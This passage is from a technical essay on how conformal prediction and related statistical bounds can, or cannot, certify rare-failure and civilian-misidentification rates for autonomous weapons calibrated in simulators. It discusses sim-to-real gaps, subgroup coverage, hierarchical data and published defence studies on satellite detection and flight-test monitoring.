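Before a system goes to a new range or theatre, its developer would freeze the classifier and the simulator and register a radius with an outside body, along with the definition of the distance and the conditions the radius covers. Afterwards, an independent team would label a random sample of the images the system processed in the field. Suppose the developer had calibrated at 90% and registered a total variation distance of at most 0.05, which implies coverage of at least 85%. If the prediction sets contained the true label for 160 or fewer of 200 sampled images, the team could reject the claim at the 5% level. Registration matters because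 a developer who sees the field results first can always find a radius that would have worked, as happened with the wildlife photographs.

A single estimate that held would prove little. By the formula for a clean record, 29 registered estimates that all held would support the claim that such estimates fail at most 10% of the time, if the cases were independent and resembled the next one. Developers would have to publish the failures too. No single weapon programme is likely to produce 29 cases, but developers of drones, driving systems and target classifiers could pool their results if they agreed on which cases are similar enough to count.

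A good record in new weather and terrain would rebut much of the sceptics' case, but it would be weaker evidence about an adaptive enemy. To test against one, a separate team could design decoys and disguises without telling the developer and use them on the range after the developer had registered the radius. If the registered radii still held, the sceptics would have to argue that real enemies are more inventive than the team. If the radii failed repeatedly, a bound that depends on a radius would deserve no more trust than the developer's opinion of the simulator.

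## Whether the bounds can reach rare failures

Even a radius that everyone accepts may be too large to support the most important claims. A safety board may require that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of a weapon's engagements involve an attack on a civilian vehicle, whereas most of the target failure rates so far have been 5% or 10%.

### The counting limit

A conformal threshold is finite only if α is at least 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration examples. Below that level, the prediction set must contain every label. An α of one in 100,000 therefore requires at least 99,999 examples, and one in a million requires at least 999,999. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the worst calibration score, which can differ greatly between calibration sets. Under the no-failure rule, a 95% confidence bound of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 runs without a failure, and a bound of one in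 a million requires about three million.

Live testing cannot produce this many trials. A test range running 20 trials a week would take 96 years to complete 100,000. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, a simulator that takes a minute per run would complete three million runs in 50 hours. Calibration at these levels therefore has to use simulated data.

Reweighting raises the requirement further. For a smoky image with a likelihood ratio of 6, weighted conformal prediction needs about 600,000 simulated images at a level of one in 100,000. Pournaderi showed that large weights often do less harm than they seem to, but this advantage disappears for rare failures. In his subgroup example, the average weight among the heaviest cases rises from 5.2 at α = 5% to 21 at α = 0.1%, because the heaviest 0.1% of cases all come from the rare subgroup. Clipping the weights doesn't help either. In this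 example it loses a percentage point of coverage, which is tolerable at a 5% target but is 1,000 times a target of one in 100,000.

### Four assumptions about the gap

Suppose that 3,000 simulated runs without a failure support a simulated failure probability p of at most 0.1%. The bound for combat depends on what the developer assumes about the gap:

- **Total variation distance of at most 0.05.** No event's probability can differ by more than five percentage points, so the bound is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%.
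- **Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.05.** This divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over combat cases. By the reduction to two biased coins, the worst combat failure probability z solves z ln(z/p) + (1−z) ln((1−z)/(1−p)) = 0.05. For p = 0.001, z is about 2.3%.
- **Chi-squared divergence of at most 0.05.** The bound is p + √(0.05 × p(1−p)), which is 0.1% + 0.7%, or about 0.8%. With the factor of one half that Cauchois and colleagues include in their definition, it is 1.1%.
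- **Likelihood ratio of at most 10.** Each simulated failure counts at most ten times as much in combat, so the bound is 10 × 0.1% = 1%.

The table gives the approximate combat bound for larger numbers of simulated runs with no failures. The last column gives the number of failure-free runs that would support a claim of one failure in 100,000 engagements.

| Assumption | 3,000 runs | 300,000 runs | 3 million runs | Runs for one in 100,000 |
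|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator is exact | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 300,000 |
| Total variation 0.05 | 5.1% | 5.001% | 5.0001% | no number suffices |
| Kullback–Leibler 0.05 | 2.3% | 0.87% | 0.64% | a number with over 2,000 digits |
| Chi-squared 0.05 | 0.8% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 1.5 billion |
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 3 million |

The total variation bound never goes below its radius, because a radius of 0.05, for example, allows 5% of engagements to be of a kind the simulator never produces, and all of them could fail. The other three assumptions exclude such engagements, so their bounds go to zero as p does, but at very different rates.

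The chi-squared bound shrinks roughly with the square root of p, so 100 times as many clean runs make it about ten times smaller. The Kullback–Leibler bound shrinks far more slowly. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) derives the worst case for very small p and shows that this bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/p). Even with a simulated failure probability of one in a trillion, the combat bound is about 0.24%. Only the capped ratio gives a bound that shrinks in proportion to p.

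A radius of 0.05 represents a different amount of change under each distance, so the rows don't rank the assumptions by caution. The smoke example allows a fairer comparison. When the share of smoke rises from 10% to 60%, the total variation distance is 0.5, the Kullback–Leibler divergence 0.75, the chi-squared divergence 2.78 and the largest likelihood ratio 6. Starting from p = 0.1%, the combat bounds are about 50%, 18%, 5.4% and 0.6%, respectively. The last is exactly the combat failure rate if every simulated failure occurred in smoke. For a change in the mix of known conditions, a capped ratio therefore gives a much tighter bound that is still correct.

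### What a capped ratio claims about the world

A cap of 10 means that no type of engagement, however narrowly defined, is more than ten times as common in combat as in the simulator. For a failure bound, the cap only has to hold for failures, so the developer is claiming that the weapon fails in simulation at least a tenth as often as it does in combat.

The cap permits very large changes in how often common conditions occur. For example, heavy jamming could occur in 10% of simulated engagements and in all real ones. However, the cap excludes any condition that never occurs in simulation. Suppose the real weapon has a fuse fault that the simulator lacks, and the fault causes a failure in one engagement in 10,000. The total variation distance could be as small as 0.0001, but the likelihood ratio is infinite, and the failure rate is ten times the limit of one in 100,000.

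A developer can guarantee part of the cap by simulating ten conditions in equal proportions, which keeps the ratio for each condition at 10 or below. The developer still has to assume that the weapon fails as often in each simulated condition as in the corresponding real one. Pournaderi treats the cap as known and warns that the largest ratio in a sample is not a certified maximum.

Checking the cap against field data is hardly practical for rare failures. Suppose simulation supports a failure rate of one in a million and the cap is 10. Confirming in the field that failures are no more than ten times as common as in simulation would require about 300,000 engagements without a failure. Those engagements would on their own support the claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. The cap is therefore useful only if something other than field data justifies it, such as an engineering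 analysis of how the weapon can fail.

### Sampling error and the gap

The combat bound combines sampling error, which is uncertainty about the simulator's own failure probability, with the gap between that probability and the one in combat. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the gap. Going from 3,000 clean runs to three million cuts the sampling error by a factor of 1,000, but under the total variation assumption the bound only falls from 5.1% to 5.0001%.

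A developer who ignores the gap can turn a true bound into a false one by running more simulations. With the fuse fault, the weapon's real failure probability is at least 0.01%. The 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean runs may well be true, because its margin for sampling error happens to cover the fault. The 0.0001% bound from three million clean runs is too low by a factor of at least 100.

Vincent and colleagues calculated this effect for their bound on a robot's average cost. If the one-sided gap between simulation and reality is one percentage point and the developer makes no allowance for it, a bound with a nominal confidence of 95% has a guaranteed confidence of 92% after 100 runs, 81% after 1,000 and 60% after 3,000. They also tested failure bounds that do allow for a gap, using a simulated four-legged robot whose starting position they made more or less variable than in calibration. Whenever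 the failure probability rose by no more than the allowance, the bounds kept their nominal confidence. Because the calibration and test runs were both simulated, this checks the formula but not whether a developer's chosen allowance covers the gap to reality.

### Extrapolating beyond the worst observed score

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very rare large values, offers a way around the counting limit. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, fit a curve to the largest calibration scores and extend it past the data:

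1. Choose a level u that 95% of the calibration scores stay below.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above u. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which determines how quickly very large scores become rare. Under mild conditions, the scores above a high enough level approximately follow it, whatever the original distribution.
3. Compute the score that a new case would exceed with probability α/2:

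> u + (σ/ξ) × ((0.05/(α/2))^ξ − 1)

4. Set the threshold at the upper end of a confidence interval for this score, to allow for errors in the fit. Half of α covers the chance that the interval is wrong, and the other half covers the chance that a new score exceeds it.

The estimate for rare failures depends heavily on the shape. Suppose a weapon misses by more than 10 metres in 50 of 1,000 simulated runs, and the fitted scale is 2 metres. The miss distance exceeded once in 100,000 runs is 18 metres if the shape is −0.2, 27 metres if it is 0, and 55 metres if it is 0.2. A shape estimated from 50 values has a standard error of about 0.14, so one could hardly tell these three shapes apart from the data. This is why Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of an interval.

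The tests used artificial data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points and error levels from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals in most of these settings. The new method's intervals were finite, and its most cautious version reached the target coverage on average in every setting when the underlying predictions were ideal. With a realistic neural network, that version fell slightly short at one in 100,000 with the largest calibration set. Its calculation also failed in up to 85% of repetitions with 1,000 points, though never with 10,000.

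They also predicted the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, calibrating on ten years of data and testing on the next 38. With weights that favoured calibration days from the same season, the method met its targets down to a level of one in 10,000. At that level, only 1.4 days in the test period would be expected to exceed the interval. Even if none did, the true rate could still be twice the target, so the test gives weak evidence at the rare levels where the method is most needed. Pasche and colleagues also excluded all data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift. The test therefore covers a seasonal pattern that repeats every year, but not a lasting change such as the one from simulator to combat.

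The method gives up the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. Pasche and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because no one can prove such a bound beyond the range of the data without further assumptions about the distribution. In their review, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) argue more generally that any guarantee in a region without data needs an added assumption, because there is no information there.

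Extrapolating from the tail assumes that the largest observed scores come from the same process as the larger ones not yet observed. This may hold for ordinary guidance errors, but not for a navigation fault that sends one weapon in 10,000 several kilometres off course, because 1,000 runs would probably not include that fault. The method also needs a graded score, because a record of passes has no tail to fit. A classifier score that cannot exceed 1 leaves little room to extrapolate.

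Extrapolation also reduces the number of simulated runs needed, but a weapon developer can produce those easily, so the counting limit rarely matters in simulation. It would be more useful for live trials, which are scarce, but 5% of 100 live trials is only five scores, too few for a reliable fit.

### Bounds on the average of the worst cases

A failure probability doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the average miss distance in the worst 1% of engagements.

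Vincent and colleagues use simulated runs to bound CVaR, the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes. The developer must know the largest possible loss, because otherwise an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be bad enough to raise the average to any value. The number of runs needed for a useful bound grows with the inverse square of the share. At 95% confidence, it is about 15,000 for the worst 1% and about 15 billion for the worst one in 100,000. With fewer runs, the bound is the largest possible loss. A one-sided gap of 0.05 between simulation and reality has the same effect for any share of 5% or less, however many runs the developer adds.

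If every real miss distance is within 0.1 metres of its simulated partner, the kind of limit that Long and colleagues used, CVaR also changes by at most 0.1 metres, however small the share of worst runs it averages. If only the average difference is limited to 0.1 metres, the bound becomes useless for very small shares, because the whole difference could fall on one run in 100,000. That run could then miss by an extra 0.1 × 100,000 metres, or 10 kilometres.

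*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) studies this inflation in general and proves that limits on average movement can greatly inflate the worst-case CVaR as the share shrinks. Chi-squared and similar divergences inflate it too, though less severely when large losses are very rare. Deo instead extrapolates the tail from a level with enough data, then allows only distributions whose tails are no heavier than the extrapolated one. On artificial data, Danish fire insurance losses and stock returns, this gave much smaller worst cases than the standard methods without understating the risk. But the method estimates the tail from samples of the distribution in question, so for combat a developer would have to assume the disputed point, that the simulator's tail has the right shape.

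Conformal methods can also control CVaR directly. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) does so with an ordinary calibration set, but its guarantee requires exchangeable losses that are monotone in the threshold, so it does not cover distribution shift.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop exchangeability and adjust the system after every outcome, as adaptive conformal inference does. Their method keeps a running estimate c of the loss at which the worst cases begin. After each outcome, it computes

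> c + (amount by which the loss exceeds c) / (share of worst cases)

and makes the system more cautious if the result is above the target. For a fixed c, the average of this quantity over all outcomes is never below the CVaR of the observed losses. A changing c can bring the average below the CVaR, but the method's rule for updating c limits this shortfall to an amount that shrinks as outcomes accumulate. Holding the average at the target therefore controls CVaR in the long run. A good estimate of c keeps the system from being more cautious than necessary.

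The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the losses, but it requires a known maximum loss and a report of every outcome. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, the formulas guarantee a CVaR within 0.1 of the target after about 100,000 outcomes for the worst 10%, and after more than 600 million for the worst 1%. Actual convergence may be much faster. The tests covered investment portfolios and harmful text from language models under shifting conditions, where feedback is far more plentiful than it would be for a weapon.

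### Importance sampling with guarantees

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed by making failures more common and then weighting the results to correct for it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the approach for systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars. Suppose a weapon fails only in severe crosswinds, which occur in one simulated engagement in 10,000. A tester runs 10,000 simulations and puts severe crosswinds in half of them, so each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of the crosswind runs fail, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce one failure.

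The tester may not know all the ways in which the weapon can fail. If it also fails in rare combinations of low sun and high speed, and the chosen runs contain none of them, the estimate is too low and the tester cannot detect the error from the results. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents an algorithm that learns at each step of a run which disturbances lead to failure. On four test systems, it gave more accurate estimates than ordinary simulation or earlier importance sampling, but it may still miss some kinds of failure on other systems.

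*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) gives a guarantee under an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Roughly, this means that if the system fails in some conditions, it also fails when every disturbance is at least as severe. The method uses this property to train a neural network to identify a region that contains all the failures, then estimates the probability of that region. Because the region may also contain some successes, the result is an upper bound on the failure probability. The paper shows that other methods can underestimate the probability without warning even when the assumption holds. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief and Bai, 2021) presents the same approach and tests it on driving algorithms in simulation.

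The assumption is plausible for wind and sensor noise but doubtful for software with several operating modes. An autopilot might fail in moderate wind because it switches modes there and work well in strong wind. The assumption is also doubtful for classifiers, because a partly hidden truck may be harder to identify than one so well hidden that the system ignores it.

These methods estimate the simulator's own failure probability, so they reduce only the sampling error. Under the chi-squared assumption, they could make the equivalent of 1.5 billion clean runs feasible. They cannot find the fuse fault, because the simulator does not contain it and so cannot produce it under any conditions.

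## What an average guarantee says about one engagement or one mission

A commander decides about one vehicle on one night, but 90% coverage is an average over all the images the system might process. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stronger and requires the prediction sets to contain the truth 90% of the time for each kind of case, or even for each input.

Suppose the vehicle classifier's sets contain the true label for 95% of daytime images and 60% of night images, and one image in seven is taken at night. Overall coverage is then 6/7 × 95% + 1/7 × 60% = 90%, which meets the developer's target, but a force that fights only at night gets only 60% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which a doctor's statements are right for 95% of all patients but could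 be wrong for every patient under 25.

### Why nobody can promise coverage for every input

Without assumptions about the distribution, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible image has to return useless sets, for much the same reason as a method that guarantees coverage under an unknown covariate shift. A group of images nearly identical to a given one can be so rare that the 1,000 calibration images almost certainly include none of them. The calibration data then give no information about which label is true in this group, so for almost every image the method has to include each label in its set at least 90% of the time. Intervals for a number, such as a position error, are again infinitely long on average.

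Barber and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. They ask whether a method can meet a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way is to keep the overall miss rate at or below α × δ, because then no subgroup of that size can have a miss rate above α, even if it contains all the misses. To protect every subgroup as large as the night images, the developer would calibrate at 98.6% and use the 987th smallest score instead of the 901st. Protecting every subgroup that makes up 1% of cases requires calibrating at 99.9%, which means using the largest of the 1,000 scores. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better, measured by the average width of the intervals.

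### Calibrating by group

A developer who names the groups in advance can get a coverage guarantee for each one. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each group separately. With 143 night images and 857 day images, the night threshold is the 130th smallest night score and the day threshold is the 773rd smallest day score. The night sets grow and the day sets shrink, and both groups get at least 90% coverage.

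Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer images per group. With 143 images, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the day images. If the developer also separates three kinds of weather, three distances and six backgrounds, there are 108 groups. Each needs at least 9 images for a finite threshold, or 972 in total if they are evenly spread. A group with only 9 images has about a 4% chance of coverage below 70%. The developer can generate more images in a simulator, but usually can't collect them on a live range.

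Mondrian groups cannot overlap, yet one engagement may take place at night, in smoke and at long range. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow overlapping groups by replacing the single threshold with a function of the input. The function adds up one adjustment for each group the image belongs to. The method fits it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average, and includes the new image in the fit with a guessed score. For independent draws from one distribution, coverage in each group G is then at least 1 − α, and if the scores are continuous it is at most

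> 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of cases in G)

With 1,000 images and four groups, a group that makes up 10% of the images has coverage between 90% and 94%. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper limit is above 100%, so the sets for that group may be much larger than necessary.

The method also protects against covariate shift. If each group has at least 90% coverage, overall coverage stays at 90% or more however often each group occurs. Unlike weighted conformal prediction, the method therefore doesn't require a forecast of the share of smoke. Gibbs and colleagues extend this from groups to families of likelihood ratios. For very rich families they cannot guarantee exactly 90%, but their method estimates the actual coverage under each shift.

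The developer still has to choose the family beforehand. Like reweighting by condition, the method assumes that each group has the same distribution in use as in calibration. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that choosing the family requires precise knowledge of the expected shifts and that the stronger guarantee can make the sets larger.

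For a weapon, the most important group is probably civilian vehicles, which the system cannot identify beforehand. The developer can still calibrate by label, computing the threshold for "civilian vehicle" from images of civilian vehicles only. At a 0.1% miss rate, this takes at least 999 such images. If simulated civilian vehicles are exchangeable with real ones, at most 0.1% of real ones will get a prediction set that omits that label, however many there are in the area.

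Even this guarantee is an average over vehicles, not attacks. Suppose a weapon watches a town with 10,000 civilian vehicles and 20 tanks, and attacks whenever every label in the set is a legitimate target. With a 0.1% miss rate, it could attack 10 civilian vehicles. If it also attacks all 20 tanks, a third of its attacks hit civilians. The probability that a particular attack is a mistake depends on the mix of vehicles, which calibration does not provide.

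### Many images of one vehicle

Calibration sets often contain many images of the same vehicle or many runs of the same scenario. These resemble one another more than they resemble a new case, so they are not exchangeable with it. Suppose the 1,000 images show only five vehicles, 200 images each, and all images of one vehicle have nearly the same score. The threshold for 90% coverage, the 901st smallest score, then comes from the highest-scoring vehicle. A sixth vehicle has a 1 in 6 chance of scoring higher than all five, so coverage for it is about 83%, not 90%. Raising the target to 99% doesn't help, because the threshold still comes from the same vehicle.

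Counting failures has the same problem. Suppose 3,000 runs without a failure consist of 100 runs in each of 30 scenarios. If the weapon either always succeeds or always fails in a given scenario, there are only 30 independent results. They give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure probability, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent runs.

Hierarchical conformal prediction corrects the calibration. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) assumes that the groups are exchangeable and that the examples within each group are exchangeable. With K calibration groups, each group gets a weight of 1/(K+1), split equally among its examples. The remaining 1/(K+1) goes to an infinite score, which stands for the new group.

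With 20 vehicles and 50 images of each, every image has a weight of 1/1,050, and 90% coverage requires the 945th smallest score instead of the 901st. With fewer than nine vehicles, the prediction set must contain every label, however many images each vehicle has. Lee and colleagues also show that, if there are no ties, coverage with K vehicles exceeds the target by at most 2/(K+1), or 9.5 percentage points for 20 vehicles.

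The guarantee applies to one image of a new vehicle. If a weapon takes 50 images of the same truck, all 50 prediction sets may be wrong.

For repeated measurements, Lee and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee, which limits the average squared miss rate. A developer might run each simulated scenario twice with different wind and sensor noise. The chance that both runs miss is the average squared miss rate, so the developer can calibrate on pairs of runs. At α = 0.1 the limit is 0.01, so at most 1% of scenarios can be ones where the system always misses, compared with 10% under ordinary coverage. This requires at least 99 scenarios, and it gives larger prediction sets when the underlying model is poor.

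A force that enters a new theatre may soon have a few labelled images from it. Those images cannot join the calibration set directly, because their number depends on when someone asks for a prediction, while the earlier groups are complete. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, solve this by drawing one earlier group at random, removing it, and treating the new group as if it had that group's size. They assign an infinite score to each image not yet collected. Half of the new theatre's labelled images adjust the predictions to that theatre, and the other half help set the threshold. They tested the method on artificial data and on incomes from a US household survey. Using it for a weapon would require records from several real theatres, because a simulated theatre and a real one are not exchangeable.

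### One failure in a hundred engagements

A weapon that fails in 1% of engagements will, on average, fail once in a campaign of 100 engagements. How those failures are distributed depends on their cause. The table compares three causes that each produce the same 1% average failure rate.

| Cause of failure | Chance of at least one failure in 100 engagements | Average number of failures if there are any | Chance that the engagement after a failure also fails |
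|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance each time | 63% | 1.6 | 1% |
| Fog throughout one campaign in ten, with 10% failures in fog and none otherwise | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| A flaw with a 1% chance of being in every copy of the weapon | 1% | 100 | 100% |

If failures are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one in 100 engagements is 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%. Shared causes make a campaign without failures more likely, but a campaign that has one failure will probably have many. The average rate alone cannot distinguish the three cases. A commander who sees one failure should therefore want to know its cause before the next engagement.

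If the engagements are exchangeable with the calibration images, the developer can calculate the chance of completing a series of them without a miss. Suppose the threshold is the largest of n calibration scores. The next 100 engagements contain no miss exactly when the largest of all n + 100 scores is a calibration score, which has probability n/(n + 100). With 900 calibration images, the chance of no misses is therefore 90%. Fog that lasts a whole campaign breaks exchangeability, because engagements in the same campaign then resemble one another.

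### Calibrating on whole runs

A planner faces the same problem within a single run, because an error at any step can cause a failure. There are two main ways to cover a whole run.

One way to bound the probability of at least one miss over a whole mission is to add up the miss rates of its steps, because that probability is never more than the sum, even if the steps depend on one another. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) uses this bound for a robot that plans with a learned model of its own motion. At each planned step, the method gives more weight to calibration examples from similar states and commands. The resulting error region tends to be larger where the model is less accurate, so the planner can avoid those places or leave more room there. The method did better than planners without these error bounds on a simulated car and a simulated quadcopter.

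The sum of the per-step error rates grows quickly, however. For a 90% guarantee over 100 steps, each step has to reach 99.9%, which takes at least 999 calibration examples. Srinivasan and colleagues also add a term to each step for distribution shift. Even small gaps therefore add up over the run, and the guarantee weakens further each time the robot replans.

The other way is to treat the whole run as one example and use its largest error as the score. Nine runs are then enough for a finite 90% bound, however many steps each run has, and the bound holds even if the steps depend on each other. Most of the runtime monitors described earlier use this approach. But the bound covers only runs of the length and kind that the developer calibrated on.

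The same idea works for campaigns. A developer could simulate 1,000 campaigns of 100 engagements, drawing the weather once for each campaign, and score each campaign by its worst engagement. Using the 901st smallest score as the threshold gives at least a 90% chance of a campaign without a miss, if real campaigns resemble the simulated ones. Drawing new weather for every engagement would scatter the foggy engagements across all the campaigns instead of concentrating them in some, and give the wrong threshold. Nobody has live data from enough campaigns to do this without a simulator.

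### When the safety margin changes the errors

Calibration on whole runs assumes that the controller in use also produced the calibration runs. Adding a safety margin can break this assumption. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that plan with an approximate model of the system's motion and leave a margin for its errors. The natural way to set the margin is to record some runs, score each by its largest model error, and use the conformal threshold. But the new margin changes the controller's commands, which take the system into different states, where the model's errors may be larger.

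The paper gives an example in which this is disastrous. A system on a line must stay at or above zero. In the model, it moves in the direction of the command, but the real system moves the opposite way. The calibration controller always commands a move toward zero, so the real system moves away from zero and every run is safe. Because the model is so wrong, calibration produces a large margin. The new controller then commands a strong move away from zero, and the real system crosses below it. With the paper's settings, the probability of staying safe falls from 1 to 0, and the model error exceeds the margin in every run.

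Their remedy uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022 for inputs that someone has deliberately altered. If a change can raise a case's score by at most M, then adding M to the threshold covers the changed case at least as often as the old threshold covered the original. Here the change is the switch to a new controller. The procedure repeats these steps:

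1. Run the system with the current margin r and compute the conformal threshold q from the new runs.
2. Work out a constant κ such that changing the margin by one unit changes any run's score by at most κ.
3. Choose the smallest new margin that is at least q + κ × (change in margin).

If the current margin is 1.0, the threshold from the new runs is 1.2 and κ is 0.3, the next margin is about 1.29, because 1.2 + 0.3 × (1.29 − 1.0) ≈ 1.29. The margin settles near the right value if κ is below 1/3 and the calibration error stays small.

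One test used a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, a 90% coverage target and 200 calibration runs per round. A margin calibrated only once covered the model error in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating each round without the extra term raised this to 87.2%, and the full method reached 99.8%. All three methods avoided every obstacle, so counting collisions would not have shown that the error bounds from the first two fell short of the target. On a simulated pendulum, calibrating once worked well.

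The main weakness is the constant κ. It depends on how sharply the real system can respond to a change in state or command, which the developer doesn't know exactly, and its theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of the run. Each round also needs new runs of the system. A developer who does all the rounds in a simulator gets a margin consistent with the simulator, but still has to allow for the difference between the simulator and the real system.

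Other agents can cause the same circular problem by reacting to the controller. An earlier paper from the same group, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), widens the safety radius at each change of plan by a bound on the resulting shift. Such a bound is plausible for pedestrians, who react in limited ways, but much less so for an enemy, who may abandon a road altogether after a small change in a weapon's behaviour.

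### An enemy who chooses the conditions

A guarantee that averages over conditions offers little protection if an opponent chooses the conditions. An enemy who discovers that the classifier does badly at night will move at night, and coverage will fall from 90% to 60%. Group calibration prevents this drop, but only for the groups that the developer thought of.

An enemy who captures a weapon could also look for the group whose coverage came out lowest by chance in calibration. With 20 groups of 100 calibration images each, every group's coverage is at least 90% on average over possible calibration sets, but with the one set the developer has, the worst group's coverage will typically be about 84%. The developer can raise the thresholds to allow for this, but protecting every finer subgroup that an enemy might find within a group would require returning nearly every label.

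Adversarially robust conformal prediction protects against one kind of deliberate choice, a small change to the image. The developer needs a proven limit M on how much such a change can raise the score. One way to get this limit is to add random noise to many copies of the image and average their scores. Suppose the score is between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the enemy's change has a total length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness) of at most σ/8. The average score then cannot change by more than M = 0.05. Raising a threshold of 0.85 to 0.90 preserves the guarantee even if the enemy alters every image within that limit. The arithmetic is the same as for a simulator whose scores are all slightly off, but here the limit on the score is proven, so the developer has to assume only the size of the change.

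The changes this covers are tiny. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and noise of σ = 0.25, the permitted change has a length of about 0.03. Spread evenly over the whole image, that alters each colour value by about a fiftieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit file. Changing a single colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 has a length of 1, about 32 times the limit. More noise allows larger changes but makes the classifier less accurate. The method therefore suits an enemy who can tamper slightly with a sensor's output, but not one who repaints a vehicle.

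The guarantee doesn't cover decoys, for a more basic reason. The proof compares an image with its unaltered original, and both must have the same true label. An image of an inflatable tank in a field has no such original, because removing the decoy would leave an empty field and change thousands of pixels.

New tactics may not change the images at all. If an enemy starts to move ammunition in civilian trucks, only the probability of each label given the image shifts, and a limit on changes to the images does not cover that.

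## What defence testers have tried and what the rules ask of simulation evidence

Defence researchers have applied conformal methods to satellite images and simulated test flights, but no published study appears to have calibrated a military system in simulation and then measured its coverage on real data. The closest evidence comes from radar images of military vehicles. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has released matching sets of simulated and measured images of this kind.

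### Object detection for a British satellite

Tyche is a 150 kg satellite that UK Space Command launched in August 2024. It processes images on board and has little bandwidth, so its software has to choose what to send to intelligence analysts. A month after the launch, Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory presented *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images*, which describes a way to set the error rate of such software.

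They used real images from two other sources, the Vision-1 satellite and a public set of drone photographs of objects floating at sea. For each source, they trained a small version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. YOLO proposes thousands of boxes per image, scores each one, and keeps those that score above a cutoff. The team used conformal risk control to choose the cutoff so that the average share of real objects missed stays below a limit.

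The limits were loose, at 30–50% for the satellite images and 10–30% for the drone photographs. One probable reason is that both detectors gave some real objects scores close to zero. If a tenth of the real objects score below 0.01, for example, guaranteeing fewer than 10% misses requires a cutoff below 0.01, which lets through many boxes that contain only background. Conformal risk control does not limit these false alarms, and Copley and colleagues warn that too many would frustrate analysts.

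They also adjusted the boxes so that each would contain the whole object at a chosen rate. With a 20% miss rate on the Vision-1 images, many boxes hardly changed in size, but boxes from a poor detector could become much larger.

The study used no simulated images and did not test transfer between sources. The two detectors' scores had very different distributions, so a cutoff calibrated on Vision-1 images may not work for Tyche's camera. The team left monitoring for changes in satellite data to future work.

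### A warning system for test pilots

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor that warns the pilot to abort. The team came from Stanford University, the US Air Force Academy and Edwards Air Force Base.

The study used a simple flight model with randomly drawn parameters. The simulated pilot pushes the rudder fully one way for a second, then fully the other way for a second. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must warn a quarter of a second before that happens.

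1. Simulate runs until 50 of them have become unsafe, and record what the instruments showed a quarter of a second before each failure.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from the last three readings.
3. Score each predicted state by its squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus its squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means danger.
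4. Score each unsafe example against the other 49 in the same way, and use the 50 results to set the warning threshold.

Because the calibration set contains only unsafe runs, the guarantee limits missed warnings but not false alarms. If a run is going to become unsafe, the probability that the monitor fails to warn in time is at most the chosen rate. With 50 calibration runs, that rate can't go below 1/51, or about 2%.

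The team built the monitor from ten separate sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 new runs. The miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, and the monitor raised few false alarms. An alternative score based directly on the predicted sideways acceleration did better, but it requires a safety limit simple enough to compute in flight.

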